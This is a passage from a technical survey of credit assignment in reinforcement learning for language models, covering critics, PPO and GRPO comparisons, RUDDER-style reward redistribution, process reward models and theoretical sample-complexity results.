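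This critic had looked good by the usual measure, the share of variance in returns that a critic's predictions explain. Critics in these experiments scored 70–90%. A critic can probably score that well just by recognizing which problems are easy. If the policy solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, predicting 0.9 at every step of the first and 0.1 at every step of the second explains much of the variation in outcomes, but doesn't show which steps were better.

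In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness and traced it partly to how critics produce their answers. An ordinary critic has to output a value after a single pass through the network, but judging a partial solution may take many steps of computation. Models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters made about equally large errors when trained as ordinary critics. Critics trained to reason in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10 were more accurate and improved with size. The table shows how often each kind of critic picked the best candidate.

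| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

GPT-5 predicted the policy's success less accurately than a trained 8-billion-parameter critic, even when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. General ability may not be enough to predict which mistakes a weaker model tends to make.

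Better ranking improved training only modestly. The policy with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the benchmarks, and each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. Shan and colleagues also argue that value estimates, unlike process rewards, don't change what training optimizes on average. This holds when the decay is 1 but fails when it is lower, as the "clearly" example shows.

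### Repairs for long solutions

PPO with ordinary settings can fail badly on long chains of thought. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw solutions get much shorter and accuracy fall soon after training began. As is common, they had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which gives unfinished answers low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a solution grew, so nearly every token seemed to be an improvement. GAE added up these false gains, with the largest totals going to early tokens, and this pushed the policy toward short answers.

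Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on actual returns while keeping the policy fixed. They also set the critic's decay to 1, so that all its training targets included the full final reward, but left the policy's decay at 0.95. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, accuracy with an 8,000-token context was 5.6% for ordinary PPO, 35.8% for GRPO and 41.9% for PPO with these changes.

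They also varied the policy's decay. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so some bootstrapping helped even though the critic was imperfect. The run reported as lacking separate decays has the same AIME scores as the run with a policy decay of 1, so it probably shows the benefit of lowering the policy's decay rather than raising the critic's.

A fixed decay treats a 200-token solution and a 20,000-token one alike. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made it depend on the solution's length l:

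λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05.

This α is a constant, not the learning rate. For a 10,000-token solution, the decay is 0.998, so the weight of a prediction error falls to about a third after 500 tokens instead of 20. The complete method scored 60% on AIME 2024, against 45% with a fixed decay and 33% without separate decays for critic and policy. It beat DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, by 10 points. However, four of the method's seven changes to PPO don't involve the critic, so better credit may explain only part of that lead.

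VAPO's formula scales the recency assumption with length but doesn't remove it. At the first token of a long solution, the final prediction error has a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths. The first few hundred tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

### When a critic is worth its cost

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,200 training runs to find out when PPO beats GRPO. They explain the results as a trade-off between bias and variance. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but can't correct a biased critic, so PPO should lead when each update uses few trajectories, and GRPO should catch up as the number grows.

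The results mostly followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 trajectories per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. On computer terminal tasks, which had much longer trajectories, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 trajectories per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 trajectories matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics received information hidden from the policy, such as the grading tests.

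Wei and colleagues used the same length-dependent decay as VAPO, but with larger values of α. The first token of a long solution gets almost none of the final error when α is 0.1, 14% when it is 0.5, and 51% when it is 1.5. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version with α at 0.1 but only caught up with the other two. In simulated control tasks, setting the decay factor itself to 1 gave almost the same results as setting α to 1.5. Most of the critic's benefit in those tasks apparently came from a better baseline rather than from tracing the outcome to particular steps. Yuan and colleagues measured a sharp drop at a decay factor of 1, which suggests that long mathematical solutions may be different.

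Wen and colleagues used a decay of 0, but over chunks of up to 10,000 tokens. Their method samples several continuations from the same partial proof, stops each after one chunk, and has the critic score the result, so most trajectories don't have to be completed. A chunk's credit is its score minus the group's mean. The method uses the critic only for problems where the critic's recent errors have been small, and otherwise completes the trajectories and uses real rewards.

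On olympiad-level proofs, this method passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.6%. Removing the accuracy check or cutting the chunks to 2,000 tokens made progress stop earlier. A long chunk probably changes the value enough for the critic to detect, while a single token rarely does. All tokens within a chunk still get equal credit.

A critic can also make training worse. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that adding a critic lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 90.3% to 80.7% in a model that generates blocks of tokens in parallel. The paper suggests that errors in the critic reversed the sign of many steps' credit, but it does not measure this. Zhang recommends checking a critic's output against sampled continuations or deliberate changes to a step before treating it as causal credit.

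### Traces that depend less on recency

*Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2021) changes which steps get credit by replacing the trace of the actual trajectory with a learned average over the trajectories that could have led to the current point. If two routes lead to the same room and the agent finds a reward there, steps on both routes get credit, even though the agent took only one. The average still gives less credit to more distant steps, and it is less useful for text, where each point has only one possible history.

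*Selective Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Borsa and colleagues, 2022) adds weights that can depend on the situation as well as on elapsed time. A program could give a high weight to opening a file and a low one to a closing remark. Such weights could preserve credit for an early decisive step, but they require a way to identify which steps are decisive.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, replaced distance in time with a question about probability: given how the trajectory ended, how likely is it that the policy took this step? Let h(a | s, R) be that probability for step a at point s and return R. The step's credit is

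c = (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, R)) · R.

If knowing the outcome doesn't change the probability of the step, then h equals π and the credit is zero.

In the earlier task with three coin-flip choices, only the second choice mattered. One option succeeded 80% of the time and the other 20%. Among successful trajectories, 80% took the better option, so h is 0.8 for that option and 0.2 for the other. In a success, the better option gets 1 − 0.5/0.8 = +0.375 and the worse one gets 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5. Both get zero in a failure, because R is zero. Averaged over successes and failures, the credits are 0.8 × 0.375 = +0.3 and 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3, which equal the true advantages. The first and third choices have h = 0.5 and get zero credit in every trajectory, regardless of when they occur.

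These figures use the exact hindsight probabilities, which a real program would have to learn. With rewards of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives h = π · Q/V, so learning h gives the same information as learning how the step changes the value. But learning h is a classification task, predicting from the outcome which step the policy took. For steps that rarely succeed, small errors in h can cause large errors in credit. If a step succeeds 1% of the time where the average is 50%, its credit in a success is 1 − V/Q = 1 − 50 = −49.

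Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that uses a later point in the trajectory in place of the return. In a written solution, the later text contains the earlier step, so the hindsight probability of that step is always 1, and the update becomes the same as REINFORCE without a baseline. To be useful for language models, this version would need a description of the later situation that leaves out the step itself, such as which tests now pass.

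## Return decomposition and reward redistribution

Bootstrapping carries information about the outcome back to early steps slowly, and eligibility traces give more credit to recent steps. Return decomposition uses ordinary supervised learning instead. A network learns to predict the returns of finished trajectories, and the training program works out which steps changed the prediction. Reward redistribution then replaces the single late reward with rewards at those steps, keeping the total the same.

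### Paying for changes in the prediction

The terms "return decomposition" and "reward redistribution" come from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). The method uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict the return of the whole trajectory after every step. Each step's reward is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it.

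Suppose a five-step trajectory succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The prediction before the first step counts as 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after the step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Payment | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The redistributed rewards sum to 1. Step 3 gets the largest reward, and step 4 gets a penalty even though the trajectory succeeded. The first reward probably reflects how often the policy succeeds at this task, not the effect of the first step.

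If the last prediction were 0.8 and the real return were 1, the redistributed rewards would add up to only 0.8. RUDDER adds the missing 0.2 as an extra reward after the episode ends, so the total always matches the real return.

In a written solution, the LSTM predicts the same quantity as a critic, because the text so far fully describes the situation. For each step after the first, an accurate redistributed reward therefore equals the step's advantage, as does an accurate critic's prediction error. The training differs, because the LSTM learns every prediction directly from the final return, so information about the outcome doesn't have to travel back one step at a time. The critic that Yuan and colleagues trained with a decay of 1 is nearly the same kind of predictor.

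The redistributed rewards single out individual steps only if the update uses each reward separately. One version of RUDDER credits each step with only its own redistributed reward, so step 3 gets 0.5. Many reinforcement learning methods instead credit a step with the sum of all rewards from that step on. Step 3 would then get 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is the final reward of 1 minus the earlier prediction of 0.2. The predictions in between cancel, so the network only supplies a baseline.

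Flaws in the predictor can also distort credit. If a game displays the points earned so far, a network can predict the result from the last screen alone, without using the actions that earned the points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", and counter it by giving the LSTM the differences between successive situations. Small prediction errors also create false rewards. If the true expectation stays at 0.5 while the predictions go from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.45, two irrelevant steps get +0.1 and −0.15. The LSTM's memory should reduce these false rewards, since successive predictions rely on the same stored information and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

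### What redistribution preserves

Two versions of a task are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that return-equivalent versions have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Any redistribution that keeps each trajectory's total reward the same produces a return-equivalent version, even if the predictor is poor.

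The theorem's guarantee is weak, because assigning the whole reward to a randomly chosen step would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly a policy improves, or what it learns if training stops before reaching the optimum.

A good redistribution has to do more. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call one *optimal* if, after every step, the payments still to come average zero. If the predictions in the example are accurate, the chance of success after step 3 is 0.7. The later payments then add up to +0.3 in 70% of continuations and −0.7 in the other 30%, which averages zero. In general, a redistribution is optimal exactly when the average payment for step aₜ is

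Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where Q is the expected return after taking a step. At any given point, the average payment for each possible step then differs from its Q by the same amount. A learner can therefore compare steps by averaging their immediate payments, without waiting to see what follows.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, also preserves optimal policies. A designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that scores how promising each situation is. The program then adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, the additions over a whole trajectory sum to the final potential minus the starting potential. If the final potential is always zero, the return from a given starting point changes by the same amount under every policy.

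Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping leaves the original reward at the end, so learning can still be very slow. This is true for many potentials, but not all. Suppose the potential is the prediction from the five-step example, set to zero before the first step and after the last. Shaping then adds 0.2, 0, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6 to the rewards for the five steps. With the real reward of 1, the last step's total is 0.4, so the rewards exactly match RUDDER's. In practice, the methods differ because RUDDER learns its predictions from returns and keeps revising them, while shaping traditionally uses a fixed potential.

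### Tests on delayed rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods:

- In a grid world, an agent could run from a bomb for small immediate rewards, or first go to defuse it for an even chance of 1,000 points at the end.
- In a branching tree, only the first choice was the agent's own. Chance decided the rest of the path, and every point along it added to the final reward.
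- In a second grid, moving up and then right cost 50 points immediately but earned 150 after 20 moves. Any other opening earned 50 points and nothing later.

*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return, over 100 trials. RUDDER was fastest at every delay tested, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. In the second grid it also beat three kinds of reward shaping, although the shaping potentials were based on RUDDER's own redistribution.

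The results on 52 Atari video games were less decisive. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained proximal policy optimization (PPO) with and without RUDDER, three times each per game. The version with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and ended with higher scores in 29. If the two versions were equally good, one would score higher in at least 29 of the 52 games about half the time. RUDDER did considerably better in four games selected for their long delays, including Bowling, where it rewarded the actions that steered the ball into the pins. The method thus seems to help when delay is the main difficulty and to make little difference otherwise.

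### Fitting a sum of step rewards

RUDDER predicts the return and then takes differences. Other methods learn a reward for each step directly. The simplest objective is least squares, which Efroni and colleagues studied in 2021. It chooses step rewards r̂ to minimize the average of

(R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))².

Uniform redistribution, which Gangwani and colleagues proposed in 2020, divides each return evenly among the trajectory's steps without needing such a fit. A step that occurs in many trajectories therefore receives the average of its shares.

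Uniform redistribution and least squares can disagree when steps tend to occur together. The policy in the earlier example factors in half its solutions and writes "Therefore" after 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Suppose factoring succeeds 80% of the time and the alternative 20%, whether or not the word follows. Solutions with the word then succeed 68% of the time, and those without it 32%. If the method and the word are the only two steps, uniform redistribution gives factoring 0.30 more reward than the alternative, and gives writing the word 0.18 more than omitting it. Least squares gives factoring 0.60 more and the word nothing extra, because the choice of method accounts for the whole difference in success.

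Randomized return decomposition, which Ren, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2022, falls between these two. It adds up the learned rewards of K randomly chosen steps out of T, multiplies the sum by T/K, and fits the result to the return. Its expected error over the random choices is the least-squares error plus the variance of the scaled sum. The variance term penalizes uneven rewards within a trajectory. It disappears when K = T, which leaves least squares, while K = 1 gives the same averages as uniform redistribution. With a small K, long trajectories take less computation to process, but some of the undeserved credit for "Therefore" returns.

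In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each trajectory at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return, wherever the cut falls. Each step's reward is the score of the trajectory through that step minus the score without it. A second network learns the average reward for each step in each situation. If the scores add up correctly, the expected total reward equals the original return and the optimal policies stay nearly the same. On simulated robot and maze tasks with rewards only at the end, the method learned from fewer samples and performed better than earlier decomposition methods.

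Lin and colleagues assume that the return is a sum of hidden step rewards, but a pass-or-fail reward often is not such a sum. Suppose a proof has two halves, each independently sound half the time, and earns a reward of 1 if both are sound and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting sum of separate scores for the two halves predicts 0.75 when both are sound and −0.25 when neither is.

Language models pose a further problem, because the input at each step includes all the text before it. A network could assign the entire return to the last step and zero to the others, and the sum would fit perfectly. RUDDER avoids this solution by requiring the network to predict the return well after every step.

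### Redistributing a reward model's score

The first uses of these ideas in language models mostly redistributed the score of a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model normally scores only finished responses, but its internal computations may show which words affected the score.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is RUDDER's closest descendant. It computes the reward model's score after every token and uses the change in score as that token's reward. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Since the prompt's score is the same for all responses to it, subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. The method takes little computation because one pass through the existing reward model gives all the rewards. However, there is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on finished responses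 to predict how an unfinished one will end. Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's collapse on long solutions partly to the low scores that reward models give unfinished answers.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's final score among the tokens of a response in proportion to their attention weights in the model's last layer. These weights determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. All the shares for a response have the same sign, so a poor phrase in a good response still gets a reward.

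*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. It splits a response into tokens, phrases or sentences and has the reward model score versions with some pieces blanked out. A piece's credit is the change in score when it is added, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added. Calculating this exactly for N pieces takes 2ᴺ scores, so *SCAR* groups the pieces and uses an approximation whose computation grows with N². In a review that called some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "moving", "disturbing to sit through" got negative total credit and "moving" got the most credit. The attention method gave much of the credit to the final period.

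The table shows average rewards from two of these papers. Both also tested uniform redistribution, which carries no information about which words mattered. Chan and colleagues averaged rewards over training, while Cao and colleagues tested the finished models, so rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Reward at the end | Uniform | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
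| Chan and colleagues, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The new methods have the highest reward in every row, but the results for uniform redistribution are inconsistent. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, it hurt on film reviews but helped on dialogue, where it achieved most of the gain that the attention weights did. Cao and colleagues found that it helped on film reviews and hurt on dialogue. Chan and colleagues also found that PPO with a single late reward often became unstable on long responses, while every method that spread the reward remained stable. Some of the benefit of spreading the reward therefore seems to come from easier optimization, not from identifying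 the right words.

Li and colleagues later tested the attention method on question answering and summaries with two base models, and it scored below the ordinary late reward in all six comparisons. With LLaMA-7B on question answering, PPO scored 1.46 with the late reward, −0.43 with attention weights and 3.48 with Li and colleagues' own method. Their method raised the reward in all eight of its comparisons on these two tasks, though by as little as 0.003.

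Li and colleagues also added random noise to the tokens' rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total fixed. Even with noise as large as the normal variation in these rewards, their method outperformed giving the whole reward at the end. This suggests that token rewards can help even when they are inaccurate.

A higher reward does not necessarily mean a better response, because these methods optimize the same score used to evaluate them. Language models acting as judges preferred dialogue responses from Chan and colleagues' method to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. They preferred responses from Cao and colleagues' method 61% of the time for summaries and 56% for dialogue. When Li and colleagues combined a helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, one version of their method raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

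### Payments that depend on later text

All three papers argue that their redistribution preserves optimal policies. This holds for the total reward, but PPO credits a step only with the rewards from that step on. RUDDER and *RED* are unaffected because the reward for each step is fixed once the step is complete. Under the other methods, a later step can change the rewards assigned to earlier steps, and PPO doesn't credit the later step with that change.

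If uniform redistribution splits a reward of 1 equally across ten steps, the rewards from the first step onward add up to 1, but only 0.1 remains at the last step. The last step's influence on the outcome therefore counts for a tenth of what it should.

Shapley values can favor the worse of two continuations. Suppose an opening sentence scores 0.4 by itself, and the model must choose what follows. The first continuation scores −0.6 alone and 1.0 with the opening. The second scores 0.4 alone and 0.8 with the opening. The first makes the better response, but its Shapley value is ½(−0.6 + 1.0 − 0.4) = 0, while the second's is ½(0.4 + 0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4. A learner that ignores how its choice affects the opening sentence's Shapley value would therefore choose the second. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, though the higher rewards Cao and colleagues reported suggest that it didn't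 outweigh the method's benefits in their tasks.

These methods are also hard to apply to outcome rewards in mathematics. An answer checker gives 0 to any text without a final answer, so the method in *RED* would give the whole reward to the token that completes the answer. Shapley values would give it all to the line containing the answer, since the score depends only on that line. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Li and colleagues expect little improvement on mathematics or code without specialized data.

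### Finding errors from outcome labels

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead used outcome labels to train a process reward model, a network that judges individual steps, to find the first mistake in a solution. They assumed that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. After each step t, the network gives a probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. They combined these probabilities into one for the whole solution and compared it with the label "right" or "wrong".

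The obvious way to combine the error predictions for each step is to take the highest. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the network soon predicted almost no error until the last step, where its prediction jumped. The input at the last step includes the entire solution, so an accurate prediction there is enough to predict the label. Least squares permits the same shortcut.

Their solution is a weighted average that favors high probabilities without ignoring the others:

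p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Here α is a temperature. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. For a wrong solution, training raises all the probabilities but puts the most weight on points where the probability is already high.

Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough α, only the true error labels minimize the expected loss. The proof assumes that correct answers never rest on faulty steps and that sound partial solutions appear often enough in correct solutions. If the policy never solves a problem, sound partial solutions to it appear only in failed attempts, so the network has to rely on what it learned from other problems.

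The models were trained on 445,000 mathematical solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was correct, and tested on ProcessBench, where human experts had marked the first error. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 40.2, against 38.1 for the best alternative trained without human step labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.6, against 30.9. The larger model found the first error in 51% of faulty solutions to school problems, but in only 11% to 15% of those in the two hardest sets.

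In another experiment, the method scored 64.3, nearly matching a model trained on human labels for every step. But the solution labels in that experiment showed whether people had found any error in a solution, not whether its answer was correct. To imitate outcome labels, Jia and colleagues replaced some sound solutions with faulty ones, which they also labeled correct. Replacing 20% of the sound solutions lowered the score only to 62.0.

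A solution can contain an error and still end correctly if the model later corrects the mistake. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, handle this by predicting the probability that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If a solution is valid before step 4, and step 4 has a 0.9 chance of breaking it, the chance that it is still valid falls to 0.1. If step 5 then has a 0.8 chance of repairing it and no chance of breaking it, the chance that it is valid rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The final answer supervises only the last of these validity estimates, but that estimate depends on the break and repair probabilities at every earlier step. Gan and colleagues also use human labels for some steps. Their model improved reinforcement learning results by an average of 2.1% over an established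 process reward model.

Unlike advantages, error labels would penalize a lucky guess that leads to a good outcome, but not sound reasoning that leads to a dead end. That may be desirable, but training on these labels would no longer maximize the outcome reward alone. Jia and colleagues did not use their model for reinforcement learning, and they warn that a policy might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

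### Revealing an outcome and causing it

A change in the predicted return shows that a step carried information about the outcome, but not that the step caused it.

Suppose an agent edits a faulty program and then runs the tests. The edit is right half the time, but the predictor can't distinguish good edits from bad ones. It predicts 0.5 before and after the edit, then 1 if the tests pass or 0 if they fail. Rewarding each step by the change in prediction gives +0.5 or −0.5 to running the tests and zero to the edit, even though the edit decided the outcome. The average reward for running the tests is zero, which is correct if the result doesn't influence what the agent does next. But the agent learns nothing about how to edit unless the edit also gets credit for later rewards.

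The error is worse when the choice of a step, rather than its result, predicts the outcome. In the factoring example, suppose the predictor detects the word "Therefore" but not factoring. Its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.68 if the model writes the word and falls to 0.32 if it doesn't. The word gets +0.18 and its absence gets −0.18 every time, although neither affects the outcome. More samples won't fix this, and training on immediate rewards will make the word more common. Equal credit avoids this error on average.

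There are several possible remedies:

- **Include later payments.** If "Therefore" also gets credit for every later payment, its total is the final reward minus 0.5. The predictor's mistake cancels, but so does the advantage of singling out individual steps.
- **Improve the predictor.** A predictor that recognized factoring would change its prediction when the model chose the method and not again at the word. In a written solution, perfect predictions would give perfect credit. In practice, the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested often couldn't tell which of five next steps was best.
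- **Separate actions from results.** An agent's training program can make one prediction after the agent writes a command and another after the environment responds. A test result then no longer earns credit for the command that revealed it. The edit still gets nothing unless the predictor can judge it.
- **Change the step and see what happens.** The program can return to the same point, try a different step, let the policy continue, and compare the outcomes. Replacing "Therefore" would make no difference on average, while replacing a good edit with a bad one would.

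The last remedy measures causal contribution directly, but only if both attempts start from the same situation. That is difficult when an agent has already changed files or websites because, as Zhang points out, feeding the earlier text back into the model does not restore them.

Blanking out text, as Cao and colleagues do, is also an intervention, but it changes only the reward model's input. The rest of the response stays the same, whereas a policy that had generated something else would probably have continued differently. Cao and colleagues note that the policy would ideally rewrite the missing pieces, and they use blanks as a practical approximation.

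## What is proved about learning from outcomes alone

Critics, eligibility traces and return decomposition all try to recover each step's contribution from the final reward. How well any such method can work depends on how much information is lost when the learner sees only the total reward. Several theorems address this question, most of them by counting the trajectories a suitable algorithm would need. GRPO or PPO may need a very different number.

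### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare trajectories that record the reward for every step with trajectories that record only the total, both collected by an earlier policy. To convert totals into step rewards, they apply the least-squares fit from return decomposition to half of the trajectories, then use the fitted function to fill in step rewards for the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then train on that second half.

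The conversion adds an error. With high probability, the fitted function misjudges a policy's average return by no more than a constant times

T^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N).

Here T is the number of steps, N the number of trajectories, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the bound fails. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that returns lie between 0 and 1.

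C is the *state-action concentrability*, which measures how well the data cover the policy being judged. For each point and step, the ratio is how often that policy reaches the point and takes the step, divided by how often the data-collecting policy does. C is the largest of these ratios. For example, an agent walks through 20 rooms in a fixed order and leaves each by the left or right door. The data-collecting policy chooses each door by a coin flip, and the policy being judged always goes left. The judged policy uses each left door twice as often, so C is 2. The same ratio for whole trajectories would be 2²⁰, about a million, because coin flips produce a walk that goes left every time only about once in a million walks.

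It is surprising that the smaller number is enough, because errors in the step rewards could cancel in the total. Suppose the fitted function overrates the left door in room 1 by 0.1 and underrates the left door in room 2 by 0.1. The total for left-left is correct, but the total for left-right is 0.1 too high. A quarter of the walks begin with left-right, so the mistake would show up in the least-squares fit. Errors can cancel in every total if they don't depend on the choices, as when both doors in room 1 get 0.1 too much and both doors in room 2 get 0.1 too little. Those errors are harmless because every policy's total is still correct.

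The proof generalizes this argument:

1. Given the current point, what happened before it tells nothing more about what will happen after it. If the errors nearly cancel in almost every trajectory through that point, the errors before it must add up to about the same number by every route, and the errors after it must cancel that number.
2. Points where this fails must be rare in the data. The new policy visits them at most C times as often, so they are rare for it too.
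3. A trajectory that avoids these points has a small total error, because the sums match from one step to the next.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than process feedback, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps, but that factor can be large. For 100 steps, C = 2, a thousand candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about two billion trajectories to reduce the error to 0.1, ignoring the constant.

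Such a bound may be far too pessimistic, but a learner that sees only pass or fail does need some of that extra data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a lower bound using tasks in which each step has one slightly better action, and the chance of a pass is the average of the step rewards. With 100 steps and step rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of a pass by only 0.005. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 160,000 trajectories. If each step had its own pass-or-fail score, about a dozen trajectories would be enough.

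The theorem also uses "process feedback" in a narrow sense, to mean the rewards for individual steps that add up to the return. If a mathematics solution earns 1 or 0 at the end, the reward for every step before the last is zero, so there are no intermediate rewards to recover. The theorem does not compare outcome rewards with a teacher's marks on each line, which need not add up to the final score.

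### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy. A new policy's expected total of these advantages equals its expected return minus that of the fixed policy. The fixed policy's expected return is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best.

Q-values, the expected returns after each step, can fail. In an example with the same numbers as the paper's, a model chooses method B or C and then finishes carefully or carelessly. The fixed policy chooses B and is always careless, so its expected return is 0.

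| Choices | Real return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of Q-values chooses C and loses a third of the possible return. The sum counts some of the same success twice, once when the model chooses the method and again when it finishes.

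Some process rewards are the share of continuations that succeed after a step, which estimates the step's Q-value. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie call the use of Q-values as rewards "theoretically incorrect". The problem comes from adding Q-values up along a trajectory. They can still be used to compare alternative steps from the same point, where they differ from advantages only by a constant.

### When the learner collects its own data

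In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own trajectories, so the data depend on what it has learned so far. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of this setting by its *coverability*, the smallest value of C that a single dataset can achieve for every policy. In the 20 rooms, coin-flip data give a ratio of at most 2 for every policy, so the coverability is 2.

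Their algorithm needs about C · d · T³/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best return, where C is now the coverability and d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. That is only about T times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. Their algorithm fits rewards and values jointly and favors policies that might still turn out to be good.

A learner that fits the rewards first can get stuck on the worse action. Suppose the first step earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. A wrong reward function could assign 0 to the first step, and 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2 to the second. Both functions give a total of 0.39 for action 2. If the learner adopts the wrong one, it prefers action 2 and never tries action 1, so it never sees the total of 0.40 that would reveal the error. More trajectories don't help, because they all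 contain action 2.

### A problem where only the total is uninformative

Chen and colleagues also construct a class of two-step problems in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse. The learner has to find a hidden target direction v in a space of d dimensions. It picks a direction a from a long list, and the similarity x between a and v is 1 only for an exact match. The average rewards are

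- step 1: ⅓ · (1 + x + bonus)
- step 2: ⅓ · (1 − x)

The bonus is 1/3 for the target and zero for every other direction on the list.

With step rewards, the second reward shows how close each guess was, so the learner can use earlier guesses to choose better ones and needs about d²/ε² episodes. When the learner sees only the total reward, x cancels. Every wrong direction then earns 2/3 on average and the target earns 7/9, so a wrong guess doesn't help the learner choose the next one. The number of possible directions can grow exponentially with d, and the number of episodes needed to find the target grows with it. With d = 100, the construction allows more than 600 million directions.

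This is consistent with the near equivalence, because coverability in this problem is exponential too. Each direction leads to its own second point, so no dataset can cover them all well, and the guarantee for outcome feedback also requires exponentially many trajectories. A learner with step rewards avoids the poor coverage by using the simple relation between reward and direction, which is obscured by summing the rewards.

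Feedback can also fall between these extremes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies tasks that give one score per segment of the trajectory, either a noisy sum or a pass-or-fail result. In the hidden-direction problem, whether the feedback preserves the hint would depend on where the trajectory is divided.

### Which conditions language models meet

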